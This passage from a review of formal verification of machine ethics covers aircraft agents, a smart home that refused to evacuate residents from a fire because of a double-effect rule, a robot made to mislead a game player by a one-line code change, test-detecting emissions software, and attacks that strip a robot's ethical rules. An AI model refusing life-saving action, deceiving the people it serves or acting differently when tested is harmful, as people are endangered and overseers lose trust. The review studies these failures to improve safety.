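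The earlier paper also covers an intruder that flies straight at the aircraft and copies its evasive turns. The lawful right turn fails, so the agent turns left, which breaks the turn-right rule but harms nobody. When that fails too, it returns to base. AJPF checked every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the chosen plan broke a principle, every untried plan broke one at least as serious. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered only 54 states.

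The policy records whether a plan might break a principle, but not how severe or likely the violation would be. A field with one person at the far edge counts the same as a crowded one. The aircraft would hit power lines that supply a hospital to avoid a tiny risk to that person, even though the power cut might endanger more people. A strict ranking is easier to verify and predict than a calculation of expected harm, but ignoring severity and likelihood seems a serious drawback for an aircraft.

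The proof also relies on the planner's labels, so the 2016 paper claims only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the earlier prototype, the researchers wrote the options and their labels by hand for each scenario. A real planner would have to predict the effects of a landing, and if it labelled an option wrongly, the agent would act on a false belief.

Each phase of flight has its own ranking, and the researchers assume that the aircraft is in only one phase at a time. If two situations overlapped, their combined rankings might be incomplete. For example, if one ranks harm to people above damage to runway lights and the other ranks it above damage to power lines, neither establishes whether the lights or the power lines matter more. Ghosh and Smith's method does allow for changes in context, according to *Formal Raising* (2026), and they demonstrate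 it on an uncrewed aircraft.

### Following the policy and having the right policy

According to Dennis and Fisher, verifying and validating ethical reasoning involves checking that the program follows its ethical theory and that the theory gives the expected answers in test scenarios such as the emergency landing.

The difference shows up clearly in another example from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. An uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or continue straight towards an aircraft with people on board. The text of the paper ranks a collision with the other aircraft as the worst outcome, and reports that the agent turned left. But the program listing in the same paper shows the ranks in reverse order. This is presumably a misprint, but the reversed policy would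 have a dramatic effect:

| Option | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Left, into the runway lights | 1 (own aircraft), 2 (lights) | 4, 3 |
| Right, towards the staff member | 1 (own aircraft), 3 (person) | 4, 2 |
| Straight on, towards the other aircraft | 4 (other aircraft) | 1 |
| **Least bad option** | **Left** | **Straight on** |

An agent with the ranks reversed would drive into the other aircraft and still satisfy the property that it always picks the least bad option under its policy, so a model checker testing that property would find no error. Checking a scenario property, such as "if the brakes fail and the left side has only runway lights, turn left", would reveal the mistake.

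Researchers could also use the "ethical Turing test" described in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025). They give the same dilemmas to a machine and an ethicist, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. This may be a reasonable way to compare designs, but a machine could pass despite giving a lethal answer. For a safety-critical machine, it would be better to investigate every mismatch as a possible fault.

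### Proofs about conflicting moral rules

Mermet and Simon use theorem proving instead of model checking. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (2016), they distinguish moral rules, which define what is good or bad in a given situation, from ethical rules, which set priorities between conflicting moral rules.

For example, a rule of caution limits a car to 30 km/h on ice, and a rule of respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a highway. No car can obey both on an icy highway. Mermet and Simon therefore convert the two rules and their ranking into new conditions that a car can always meet. If caution has priority, the car must:

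- obey the caution rule whenever it applies
- obey the respect rule when it applies and the caution rule does not
- obey both when both apply and some speed satisfies both.

This gives two properties that should hold at all times:

- ice → speed ≤ 30
- (highway ∧ ¬ice) → speed ≥ 80

The last condition in the list has no effect here because no speed is both below 30 and above 80 km/h. If the respect rule required a minimum of only 20 km/h, the car would have to drive between 20 and 30 km/h on an icy highway. This is useful because a car that followed only the higher-ranked rule could stop in the road and still obey it.

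Their longer example concerns an agent that turns down a meeting proposed by A and has to give a reason. It must avoid hurting A and, as a lower priority, tell the truth. It has four possible reasons, and two of them would hurt A:

| True reason | Reasons the agent may give A |
|---|---|
| It has a date with A's wife | It is ill, or it crashed B's car |
| It is ill | It is ill |
| A is bad at organising meetings | It is ill, or it crashed B's car |
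| It crashed the car that B lent it | It crashed B's car |

The agent lies only when the truth would hurt A. However, the rules apply separately to what it tells A and what it tells B, so they allow it to tell A about the car even though that news would hurt B and A might pass it on.

To prove such properties, engineers describe the agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and plans. Software then generates many small statements for a theorem prover to prove. If the prover fails, engineers can't tell whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover just didn't find a proof. A model checker's counterexample is much more helpful because it shows the steps that lead the agent to break the rule.

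Mermet and Simon criticise the 2015 consequence-engine study for considering ethics only when the agent uses a particular procedure to choose between actions. The criticism is fair if some actions can bypass the governor. It is weaker against the design by Bremner and colleagues, in which every task passes through the governor before the robot carries it out.

Mermet and Simon have worked out their method for only two moral rules at a time, and each rule can restrict variables only separately. For instance, the method cannot yet express a rule that links a car's speed to how sharply it turns, which a driver on ice has to consider. They also present no experiments with robots, so their examples show that the conversion works in principle, but not how well it would scale to a real machine.

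## Can a verified machine still act wrongly?

A verified machine can still act wrongly in at least two ways. The ethical theory it follows may have a consequence its designers did not notice, or somebody may change the program after the proof. Researchers have produced a small example of each. A smart home did not evacuate people from a fire because doing so required turning on a light, and a robot that helped a player in a game worked against the player after researchers changed one line of its code. Both examples bear on whether engineers should put explicit ethical reasoning into safety-critical machines.

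### The smart home that would not evacuate

The smart home's program evaluated its options using the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad results. The doctrine permits some actions with a bad side effect, but never an action that achieves the good result through the bad one. For example, many people who accept it would let a doctor give a dying patient a painkiller that may shorten the patient's life, but would not let the doctor end the pain by killing the patient.

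The program ran on Juno, which Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues presented in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). Juno puts an ethical reasoner called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) inside an agent that the AJPF model checker can examine. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes HERA as a software library intended for machines such as companion robots. Engineers represent a situation as a causal model and write each ethical principle as logical formulas, and HERA checks which options satisfy the formulas.

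HERA can apply several ethical theories to the same situation. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), its main drawback is that people have to build the causal model, and the machine cannot revise it when circumstances change. If the engineers leave out the possibility that smoke can fill the stairs, the house will reason as if the stairs were clear.

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the smart home's model. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The model has four causal rules:

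- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

People being safe has a utility of +10. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity. The model gives no other utilities, so the rest presumably count as 0. It also needs a rule that a fire puts the house in danger, which the printed version omits but Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides, includes. If a fire breaks out at night, the options are:

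| Option | Can people see? | Do they leave? | Are they safe? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | No | No | No | 0 |
| Lights only | Yes | No | No | −1 |
| Evacuation only | No | No | No | 0 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

A utilitarian program picks the option with the highest total utility, so it would turn on the lights and evacuate. The researchers wanted the double-effect program to do the same, but it classified the evacuation as impermissible.

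They traced the refusal to the way HERA defines a cause. One thing causes another if both are true and if making the first false, with the rest of the situation unchanged, would make the second false too. If the lights were off, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of people's safety. It also has negative utility, so the program treated it as a harm used as a means to a good. The size of the harm makes no difference, and the program would still have refused if safety had had a utility of a million.

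### Testing the five conditions

Under the principle of double effect as Dennis and Fisher formalise it, an action *a* is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad: if (a, c) ∈ I, then u(c) ≥ 0.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: for some c, (a, c) ∈ I and u(c) > 0.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one: if x ⇝ y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0.
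5. The consequences are good overall: the utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than 0.

Here u is the utility, (a, c) ∈ I means that *c* is an intended consequence of *a*, and x ⇝ y means that *x* causes *y*. (For condition 2, the paper's formula has > where its wording has "greater than or equal to". The wording makes more sense, since the formula would forbid intending anything neutral.)

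Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, but conditions 2 and 3 also fail in the model they print. The model lists two intended consequences: the lights are on (−1) and people leave the house (0). It does not list people's safety as a third. Condition 2 fails because one of the intended consequences is bad, and condition 3 fails because neither is good.

In a fire at noon, the house does not need the lights, and an evacuation has no bad consequences and a total utility of 10. Condition 3, as printed, still forbids it because the only intended consequence is that people leave, which is worth 0. The house would therefore refuse to evacuate by day too, so the lights cannot be the reason for the refusal.

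This was probably a slip in simplifying the model, because Juno's 2021 version handles intentions differently. Engineers give the system a goal, such as safety, and Juno counts the goal as an intended consequence of any action that causes it. With that change, condition 4 is the only one that fails at night, as the researchers said. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. Using electricity does not help anyone escape, so it is a side effect and no longer a means. The results for turning on the lights and evacuating at night are then:

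| Condition | Model as printed | Safety intended | Safety intended, cost moved to electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. No bad intention | Fails | Met | Met |
| 3. Some good intention | Fails | Met | Met |
| 4. No harm as a means | Fails | Fails | Met |
| 5. Good overall | Met | Met | Met |

The repair is reasonable, but it works only because someone can redescribe the negative utility of a light as a side effect. The model in Dennis's slides also gives leaving the house a utility of −1. People can't escape without leaving, so condition 4 would still block the evacuation after the repair. The 2021 paper also gives a utility of −1 to residents being awake at night. If an alarm has to wake them before they can leave, waking them is both a harm and the means of saving them.

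HERA's version of Kant's ethics would allow the alarm. Its rule is that a person may be a means to a goal only if the goal also benefits that person, and the residents benefit from being safe. Engineers who prefer double effect could limit condition 4 to serious harms, but they would then have to decide what counts as serious.

### What stakeholder approval misses

Supporters of explicit ethical rules often point out that the people affected can read and approve the values and priorities. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to reject the argument that a program applying these approved values and priorities is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Every line of the model looks sensible on its own. Electricity costs a little, safety matters much more, and people need light to see at night. The researchers themselves missed that, combined with the doctrine of double effect,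 these values would leave residents in a burning house, and a resident could approve all of it without realising this either.

One example can refute the claim that approval guarantees correct behaviour, but it can't show how often approval fails. This example is also simplified, and it comes from the system's own developers, who say they could not at first agree on how to resolve it. Approval might work better if residents judged what the house would do rather than the numbers in its model. Someone who saw "if there is a fire at night, the house does nothing" in a list of 20 situations would object immediately.

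Approval can also become outdated. Juno's values change with the context, and its designers expect users to write some of these changes while the system is running. In one example, having the lights off is worth +1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Turning off a light therefore scores 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening and +1 at night.

Suppose a resident adds a context for fires in which poor visibility is worth −10 again. A fire can happen at night, so the two contexts would give poor visibility different values. Juno requires contexts that can apply together to agree, so someone would have to restrict the night-time value to nights without a fire. A resident who approved the two contexts separately could easily miss the conflict, as the experts did when they wrote rules for care robots that were sensible individually but conflicted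 with each other.

Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine which adapts to its users could recheck its ethics against standard scenarios and warn people when a user's preferences lead to unusual results. This seems a useful safeguard for a small model like the smart home's. Rechecking would be much harder for a system like the aircraft agent, where checking one property took almost two hours. People would still have to choose the standard scenarios.

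### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

Verification needs a stated property, and for some ethical questions people disagree about what that property should be. The best-known examples come from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In other versions, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a person into its path, or save five patients by killing one person for their organs. Each intervention kills one person and saves five, but people judge them very differently when small details change, and populations disagree on the answers.

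According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, researchers tend to use dilemmas to test whether an ethical machine works. Dilemmas can reveal how a machine weighs its principles, but they make poor pass-or-fail tests because nobody can say which answer should pass.

Dennis and Fisher reply that they can check the reasoning mechanism, and scenarios where the right answer is clear, without solving dilemmas such as the trolley problem. They tried to verify that the smart home always chose to evacuate when there was a fire, day or night and regardless of other conditions. A house that refuses to turn on a light will fail this check.

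Engineers can check some properties of a machine's answer to a real dilemma even if they have not validated the answer itself. A car should never hit five people when it could avoid hitting anyone. Its choice should not change because the program lists the options in a different order. The choice should also match any policy the maker has announced, so that people can predict it and challenge it beforehand.

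Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, deny that moral disagreement is a reason not to build such machines. People agree on a great deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and they often make hard decisions without waiting for everyone to agree. A car in an emergency cannot wait either. Formosa and Ryan treat the question of who should choose a car's ethical settings (users, makers or regulators) as separate. But it is harder to separate when one setting applies to a whole fleet, because the maker is then making the same disputed choice for every car it sells, not just one choice like a driver who swerves. This is a good reason for a public body to set or at least review the policy.

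### A helpful robot and one line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed how easily a robot's ethics can be reversed. Its experiments were based on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots stood in an arena with two buttons on the floor. One robot stood in for a human player and walked towards a button without knowing which was correct. The other, the assistant, knew which button was correct.

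About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the player was heading for and simulated five options. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. It assumed that the player would always follow its pointing. An earlier version of the paper, also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives the formula it used to score each result:

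q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between a player's final position and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button, where d is 0, and over 0.99 one metre away. The program calculated one score for the human player, q_h, and one for the assistant, q_e. It combined them into a single value and chose the option with the highest value if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

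The researchers changed only the line that combined the scores:

| Version | Value it maximises | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the player switches |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Goes to the correct button and lets the player lose |
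| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button, and the player switches | Does nothing and lets the player lose |

The aggressive version differs from the ethical one by a minus sign. If the player is heading for the correct button, doing nothing gives q_h ≈ 1 and pointing to the wrong button gives q_h ≈ 0.08. The ethical robot chooses the action with the higher value, so it does nothing. The aggressive robot compares −1 with −0.08. Since −0.08 is higher, it points to the wrong button, which makes the player lose and gains the robot nothing.

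Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this weakness applies to ethical robots in general. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what they want, and the same abilities make it better at exploiting or harming them. They conclude that the risk that someone will corrupt a robot's ethics raises "serious doubts over the wisdom" of putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

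The experiments support part of this argument by showing that one small edit can make a helpful robot harmful while leaving the rest of the program intact. But the researchers owned the robot and its code, so they did not have to break into anything. They also claim that robots without explicit ethics are much harder to turn into weapons, but they did not test one for comparison. That claim is doubtful for cars. To avoid pedestrians, any self-driving car has to predict where they will go, and if its planner penalizes collisions, an attacker could reverse that penalty too. The argument is stronger for care robots, which may need information about what a person fears or whom they trust.

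The 2016 version of the paper drew a different recommendation from the same three experiments, supporting ethical robots while calling for laws to prevent their misuse. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the benefits "far outweigh the risks". He explained in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that he was no longer sure. He had changed his judgement of the risks, not found a new experimental result. In the title of his 2025 talk, he said that we "probably shouldn't" make ethical robots, and in the talk he called ethics for the people who build and use robots a much more pressing concern than ethics for the robots themselves.

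### Can verification or encryption prevent tampering?

A proof covers only the program that engineers checked, so verification cannot prevent tampering by itself. It can still help against some of the people who might change a robot's ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield list three risks:

| Who changes the ethics | Does verification help? | Does protecting the code help? |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest maker | Yes, if an independent body checks the program that is actually in the machine | No, because the maker holds the keys |
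| A user or technician who picks bad settings | Yes, if engineers verify every setting that the machine accepts | Yes, if it locks the settings |
| An outside attacker | Only by showing that an altered program fails the original checks | Partly, unless the attacker steals the keys |

Vanderelst and Winfield's example of a dishonest maker is Volkswagen in the emissions scandal of 2015. The company's software recognised official tests and reduced the cars' emissions only while a test was running. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this kind of cheating, only reputational damage and pressure from standards. This seems too pessimistic. A model checker explores what a program does outside the test as well as during it, so an authority with access to the real code would have a good chance of finding such a trick. The difficulty is making sure that the maker hands over the same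 code it installs.

It also matters which part of the program the authority checks. The proofs about Asimov's laws did not cover the code that compares dangers, so an attacker could reverse those comparisons without changing the verified part. The authority would have to check the code that scores the outcomes as well, where Vanderelst and Winfield made their change.

To prevent bad settings, they recommend fixing the robot's ethics permanently so that neither users nor technicians can change them. This would make the robot more predictable, but it conflicts with Juno's purpose of adapting to its users and would make it harder to act on successful complaints. Engineers could instead allow a limited range of settings and verify the whole range in advance, as with the delivery drone's permitted weights.

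Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protecting the ethical rules from attackers by encrypting them or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, but they expect determined attackers to steal the keys. Their two papers differ on what should happen if the server does not confirm the rules. In the 2016 version the robot shuts down, while in the 2018 version it keeps working without its explicit ethics. An attacker could therefore stop the robot or remove its ethical rules, depending on the version, by blocking its connection to the server. Shutting down is acceptable for a robot in a care home but dangerous for a car at speed.

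A safer design would keep a few simple limits, such as a maximum speed near people, in a separate component that the ethical program cannot change. These limits could stop a corrupted care robot from hitting someone, though they would not have stopped the aggressive robot from pointing to the wrong button.

### Should anyone build these machines?

Formosa and Ryan make the case for artificial moral agents, by which they mean machines that make ethical judgements and act on them without a person's input at the time. They are replying to Wynsberghe and Robbins, two critics who argued in 2019 that designers should make machines safe instead of moral. Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, and for a lift door with a sensor that stops it closing on people. They describe three kinds of situation in which it is not enough:

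- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing. A merely safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a hospital robot might if it had too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

They add that handing the decision to a person must also be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

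Critics have also suggested avoiding the need for moral machines by making robots more capable. Miller and colleagues point out that the robot that failed to save both proxy humans from the hole needed more ability rather than more ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone.

Another suggestion is to restrict the machine's surroundings. A dishwasher is safer than a humanoid robot that washes dishes because it does everything inside a box. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people would still be at risk from human drivers on all other roads, and that even on the restricted roads a car could break down or an animal could get in the way.

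These arguments show that somebody has to make ethical choices about the machine's behaviour, but not that the machine has to reason about them. Formosa and Ryan themselves describe a car that counts the people in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. Designers could program the same swerve as a fixed rule that doesn't mention happiness, and the car would behave identically. Explicit ethical reasoning is most useful when situations are too varied for fixed rules and too urgent for a person to decide. Cases where a patient refuses medicine are varied but rarely urgent, so the robot can usually call a nurse. An aircraft that loses its radio link and has to choose an unfamiliar landing site meets both conditions.

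Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections to artificial moral agents, but none of the nine concerns tampering, so their case does not refute Vanderelst and Winfield's. For a particular machine, a designer would have to compare the harm that ethical reasoning could prevent with the harm that someone could do by tampering with the machine, and there is little evidence on either.

Dennis's slides describe an intermediate position, in which the machine uses ethical reasoning only as a fallback, as in her group's uncrewed aircraft. This would have saved the people in the smart home, because the house would have followed an ordinary plan to turn on the lights and evacuate whenever there is a fire, without applying the principle of double effect.

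The fallback also keeps the machine predictable most of the time, but it does nothing when an ordinary plan applies and is wrong. A care robot with a plan to repeat a reminder could go on reminding someone who has just had bad news, because the plan is still available. An attacker could also trigger the ethical program by making the ordinary plans fail, so that program needs protection even if it rarely runs. It may need more testing than the rest, since engineers will see little of it in normal service. A fallback seems the better choice for a machine with good rules for ordinary situations, such as an aircraft, and a weaker choice for a care robot whose ordinary work constantly involves people's wishes.

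Researchers disagree about whether to give machines morals. *Is there a need for robots with moral agency?*, a paper on social robots, reports that researchers have largely dismissed the idea, partly because some consider it a threat in itself. FEAR, by contrast, describes new interest in specifying and validating ethical reasoning. The programme for Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop, *Opportunities and Limitations of Artificial Moral Agents*, mentions views ranging from the claim that machine ethics is a dead end to the claim that AI can make some moral decisions but not others.

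### Who is responsible?

Vanderelst and Winfield hold that robots are tools, so people are always responsible for their behaviour. Formosa and Ryan discuss the worry that if a machine makes some decisions itself, its developers and owners may not be fully responsible for the results, leaving a gap where nobody is. They think regulation can close this gap by making manufacturers or owners take full legal responsibility, and they cite a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance policy that all users of self-driving cars would pay. They compare the owner of such a machine to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every movement.

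The comparison with a dog works less well for a designed machine, because people wrote the smart home's causal model, chose its ethical theory and decided which scenarios to check, whereas nobody wrote the dog's reasons for biting. If a real smart home decided not to evacuate its residents, the main responsibility should fall on whoever put it on sale without checking what it would do in a fire. A resident who approved the utilities should not share the blame for a consequence that the developers had missed, because makers could then use stakeholder approval to escape responsibility.

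Tampering can make more parties responsible. The attacker is to blame for the attack, but the maker may also be at fault if it left the ethical settings unprotected, and the operator if it ignored a warning. Good records would let investigators compare the program in the machine with the one engineers verified. If the two match, the fault lies in the program, its specification or the information it received. If they differ, investigators need to find out who changed the program.

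Compulsory insurance would pay injured people without waiting for a decision about who was responsible. It may not satisfy those who want to see a particular person punished, a problem that Formosa and Ryan call a "retribution gap". If users pay the premiums, the maker could also have less reason to fix a fault, so the scheme should let insurers recover the money from a maker whose design or security was at fault.

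## What if the reasoning is learned rather than programmed?

Researchers could trace the smart home's refusal to evacuate to particular numbers and conditions because people had written them down. A neural network has no such list. Engineers can still prove some facts about networks, mostly that every input in a stated region gives an output in a safe set. Where that is impractical, they can check the network's actions instead. Both approaches depend on the machine perceiving its surroundings correctly.

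### Why there are no rules to inspect

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives good answers on examples.

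A reviewer can read the trigger and guard of a rational agent's plan. The closest equivalent in a ReLU network is the pattern of which nodes output 0, because the network applies a different linear formula for each pattern. A network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article, crudely describes such a network as a structure of if-then-else statements that a person would be unlikely to write.

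The property to be checked is often harder to write than the model. To check "always recognise a pedestrian", an engineer has to define which images contain a pedestrian. For a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, that definition would be a formula over 1.8 million numbers. It would have to accept images of someone in a wheelchair, someone half hidden by a van and a child in a dinosaur costume, but reject an image of a life-size poster of a person. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, which is why developers train a network.

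Developers use labelled photographs instead, but the labels give the right answer only for those photographs. *Trustworthy AI* proposes making this gap explicit by writing D, M ⊨ P, where M is the network, P is the property and D describes the data, including data the network has not yet processed. The proof should cover images that occur in the real world, rather than every possible array of pixels. Someone then has to describe those images and show that the description is right, which is nearly the original problem. The article acknowledges this circularity and suggests checking D statistically or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand.

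Local robustness is a more modest property that engineers can write down. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it, a network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that satisfies:

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The left side is the largest change in any single input. For a photograph of a pedestrian, the property means that changing each pixel by up to δ never stops the network from detecting the pedestrian. The guarantee applies only to that photograph. It may not cover even a slight darkening of it, which could change many pixels by more than δ although a person would hardly notice.

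Engineers can also describe scenes using a network that generates images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between verification tools that includes this approach. One network draws the view from a car, given the distance to another vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the true distance when each of the five numbers varies within a small range. This replaces thousands of pixels with five meaningful inputs, but the proof covers only scenes that the first network can draw.

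### Proving that outputs stay in a safe set

All these properties have the same form. For every input x in a region X, the network's output N(x) must lie in a safe set Y. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

Suppose a tiny network decides how strongly a corridor robot should slow down. Its input x is the robot's distance in metres from the centre line, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. It has two nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. The property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A verifier could proceed as follows:

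1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each node lies between 0 and 1.
2. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1.5, so the verifier cannot yet tell whether the property holds.
3. The verifier splits the region into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.
4. When x ≥ 0, the node ReLU(−x) is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true on the other side.
5. Both halves stay below 1.5, so the property holds.

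The calculation in step 2 was too pessimistic because it allowed both nodes to be positive at once, which is impossible. Splitting fixed that, but every split can double the work, so a network with n ReLU nodes could need 2ⁿ cases. The best tools in 2026 use a more precise version of the same idea and run it on graphics processors.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft electronics. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict,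 weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover inputs that vary continuously. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote a verifier, Reluplex, which searches for an input that breaks a property. It begins with trial values that may contradict the network's arithmetic and repairs them one at a time. It splits a node into its zero and positive cases only after repairing that node five times. Their main results in 2017 were:

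| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
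| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The last failure was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table. The researchers said that retraining would address it. They later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. They may well be right, but they revised the standard after seeing the result. In a certified aircraft, someone other than the developers should approve such a change.

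These proofs cover the advisories but do not show that an aircraft following them avoids a collision, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its answers were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

The calculations have become much faster. Proving the property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks took about 110 hours in 2017. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each within a 116-second limit. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

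### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 30 sets. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, achieved these results in 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions settled |
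|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

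Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16, the largest network, but some of those properties let only one pixel change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify because their arithmetic is more complicated, even though the people who proposed them had already simplified them. VGG16 first appeared in the competition in 2022, so the largest network in 2026 was no larger than the largest in 2022. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger.

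The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for drivers. In 36 of the 45 cases, α,β-CROWN found a limited change to the image that made the network misread the sign. No tool proved the network robust in any of the other nine.

Some successful proofs also cover very small regions. In one set of 100 problems, an indoor robot has to keep recognising an object while its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of them, but a real robot's camera shakes by far more than these distances.

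Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one such network classified 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. When the developers trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Making a car's network provably robust to camera noise would not be worthwhile if the car then overlooked more pedestrians.

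Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. It may have a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer set had few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The second-placed tool had no recorded errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which seems essential before a regulator relies on any of these tools.

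### Checking the actions with a shield

In runtime enforcement, the learner proposes an action and a separate component, the enforcer, allows, blocks or changes it, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the learner. A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute in advance from a model of the machine and its surroundings. It keeps the machine out of any state from which harm would be unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

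Suppose a learned program controls a corridor robot's speed, from 0 to 3 metres per second. Each second, the robot can speed up by 1, hold its speed or slow down by 1, and it then travels at the new speed for one second. It must always stay at least 1 metre from a parked trolley. Engineers can compute the shield as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the robot is less than 1 metre away as bad.
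2. Mark a state as bad if every available action leads to a bad state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

For example, being 2 metres away at 3 m/s is bad, because even if the robot slows to 2 m/s it travels the whole 2 metres. Being 1 metre away at 2 m/s is also bad. On the next pass, being 3 metres away at 3 m/s becomes bad too, because slowing down leaves the robot 1 metre away at 2 m/s. The process then stops. A robot at 3 m/s needs at least 4 metres, one at 2 m/s needs 2 metres, and a slower one needs 1 metre.

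Suppose the robot is now 5 metres away and moving at 2 m/s:

| Proposed action | State one second later | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 2 m away at 3 m/s | Blocks it |
| Hold speed | 3 m away at 2 m/s | Allows it |
| Slow down | 4 m away at 1 m/s | Allows it |

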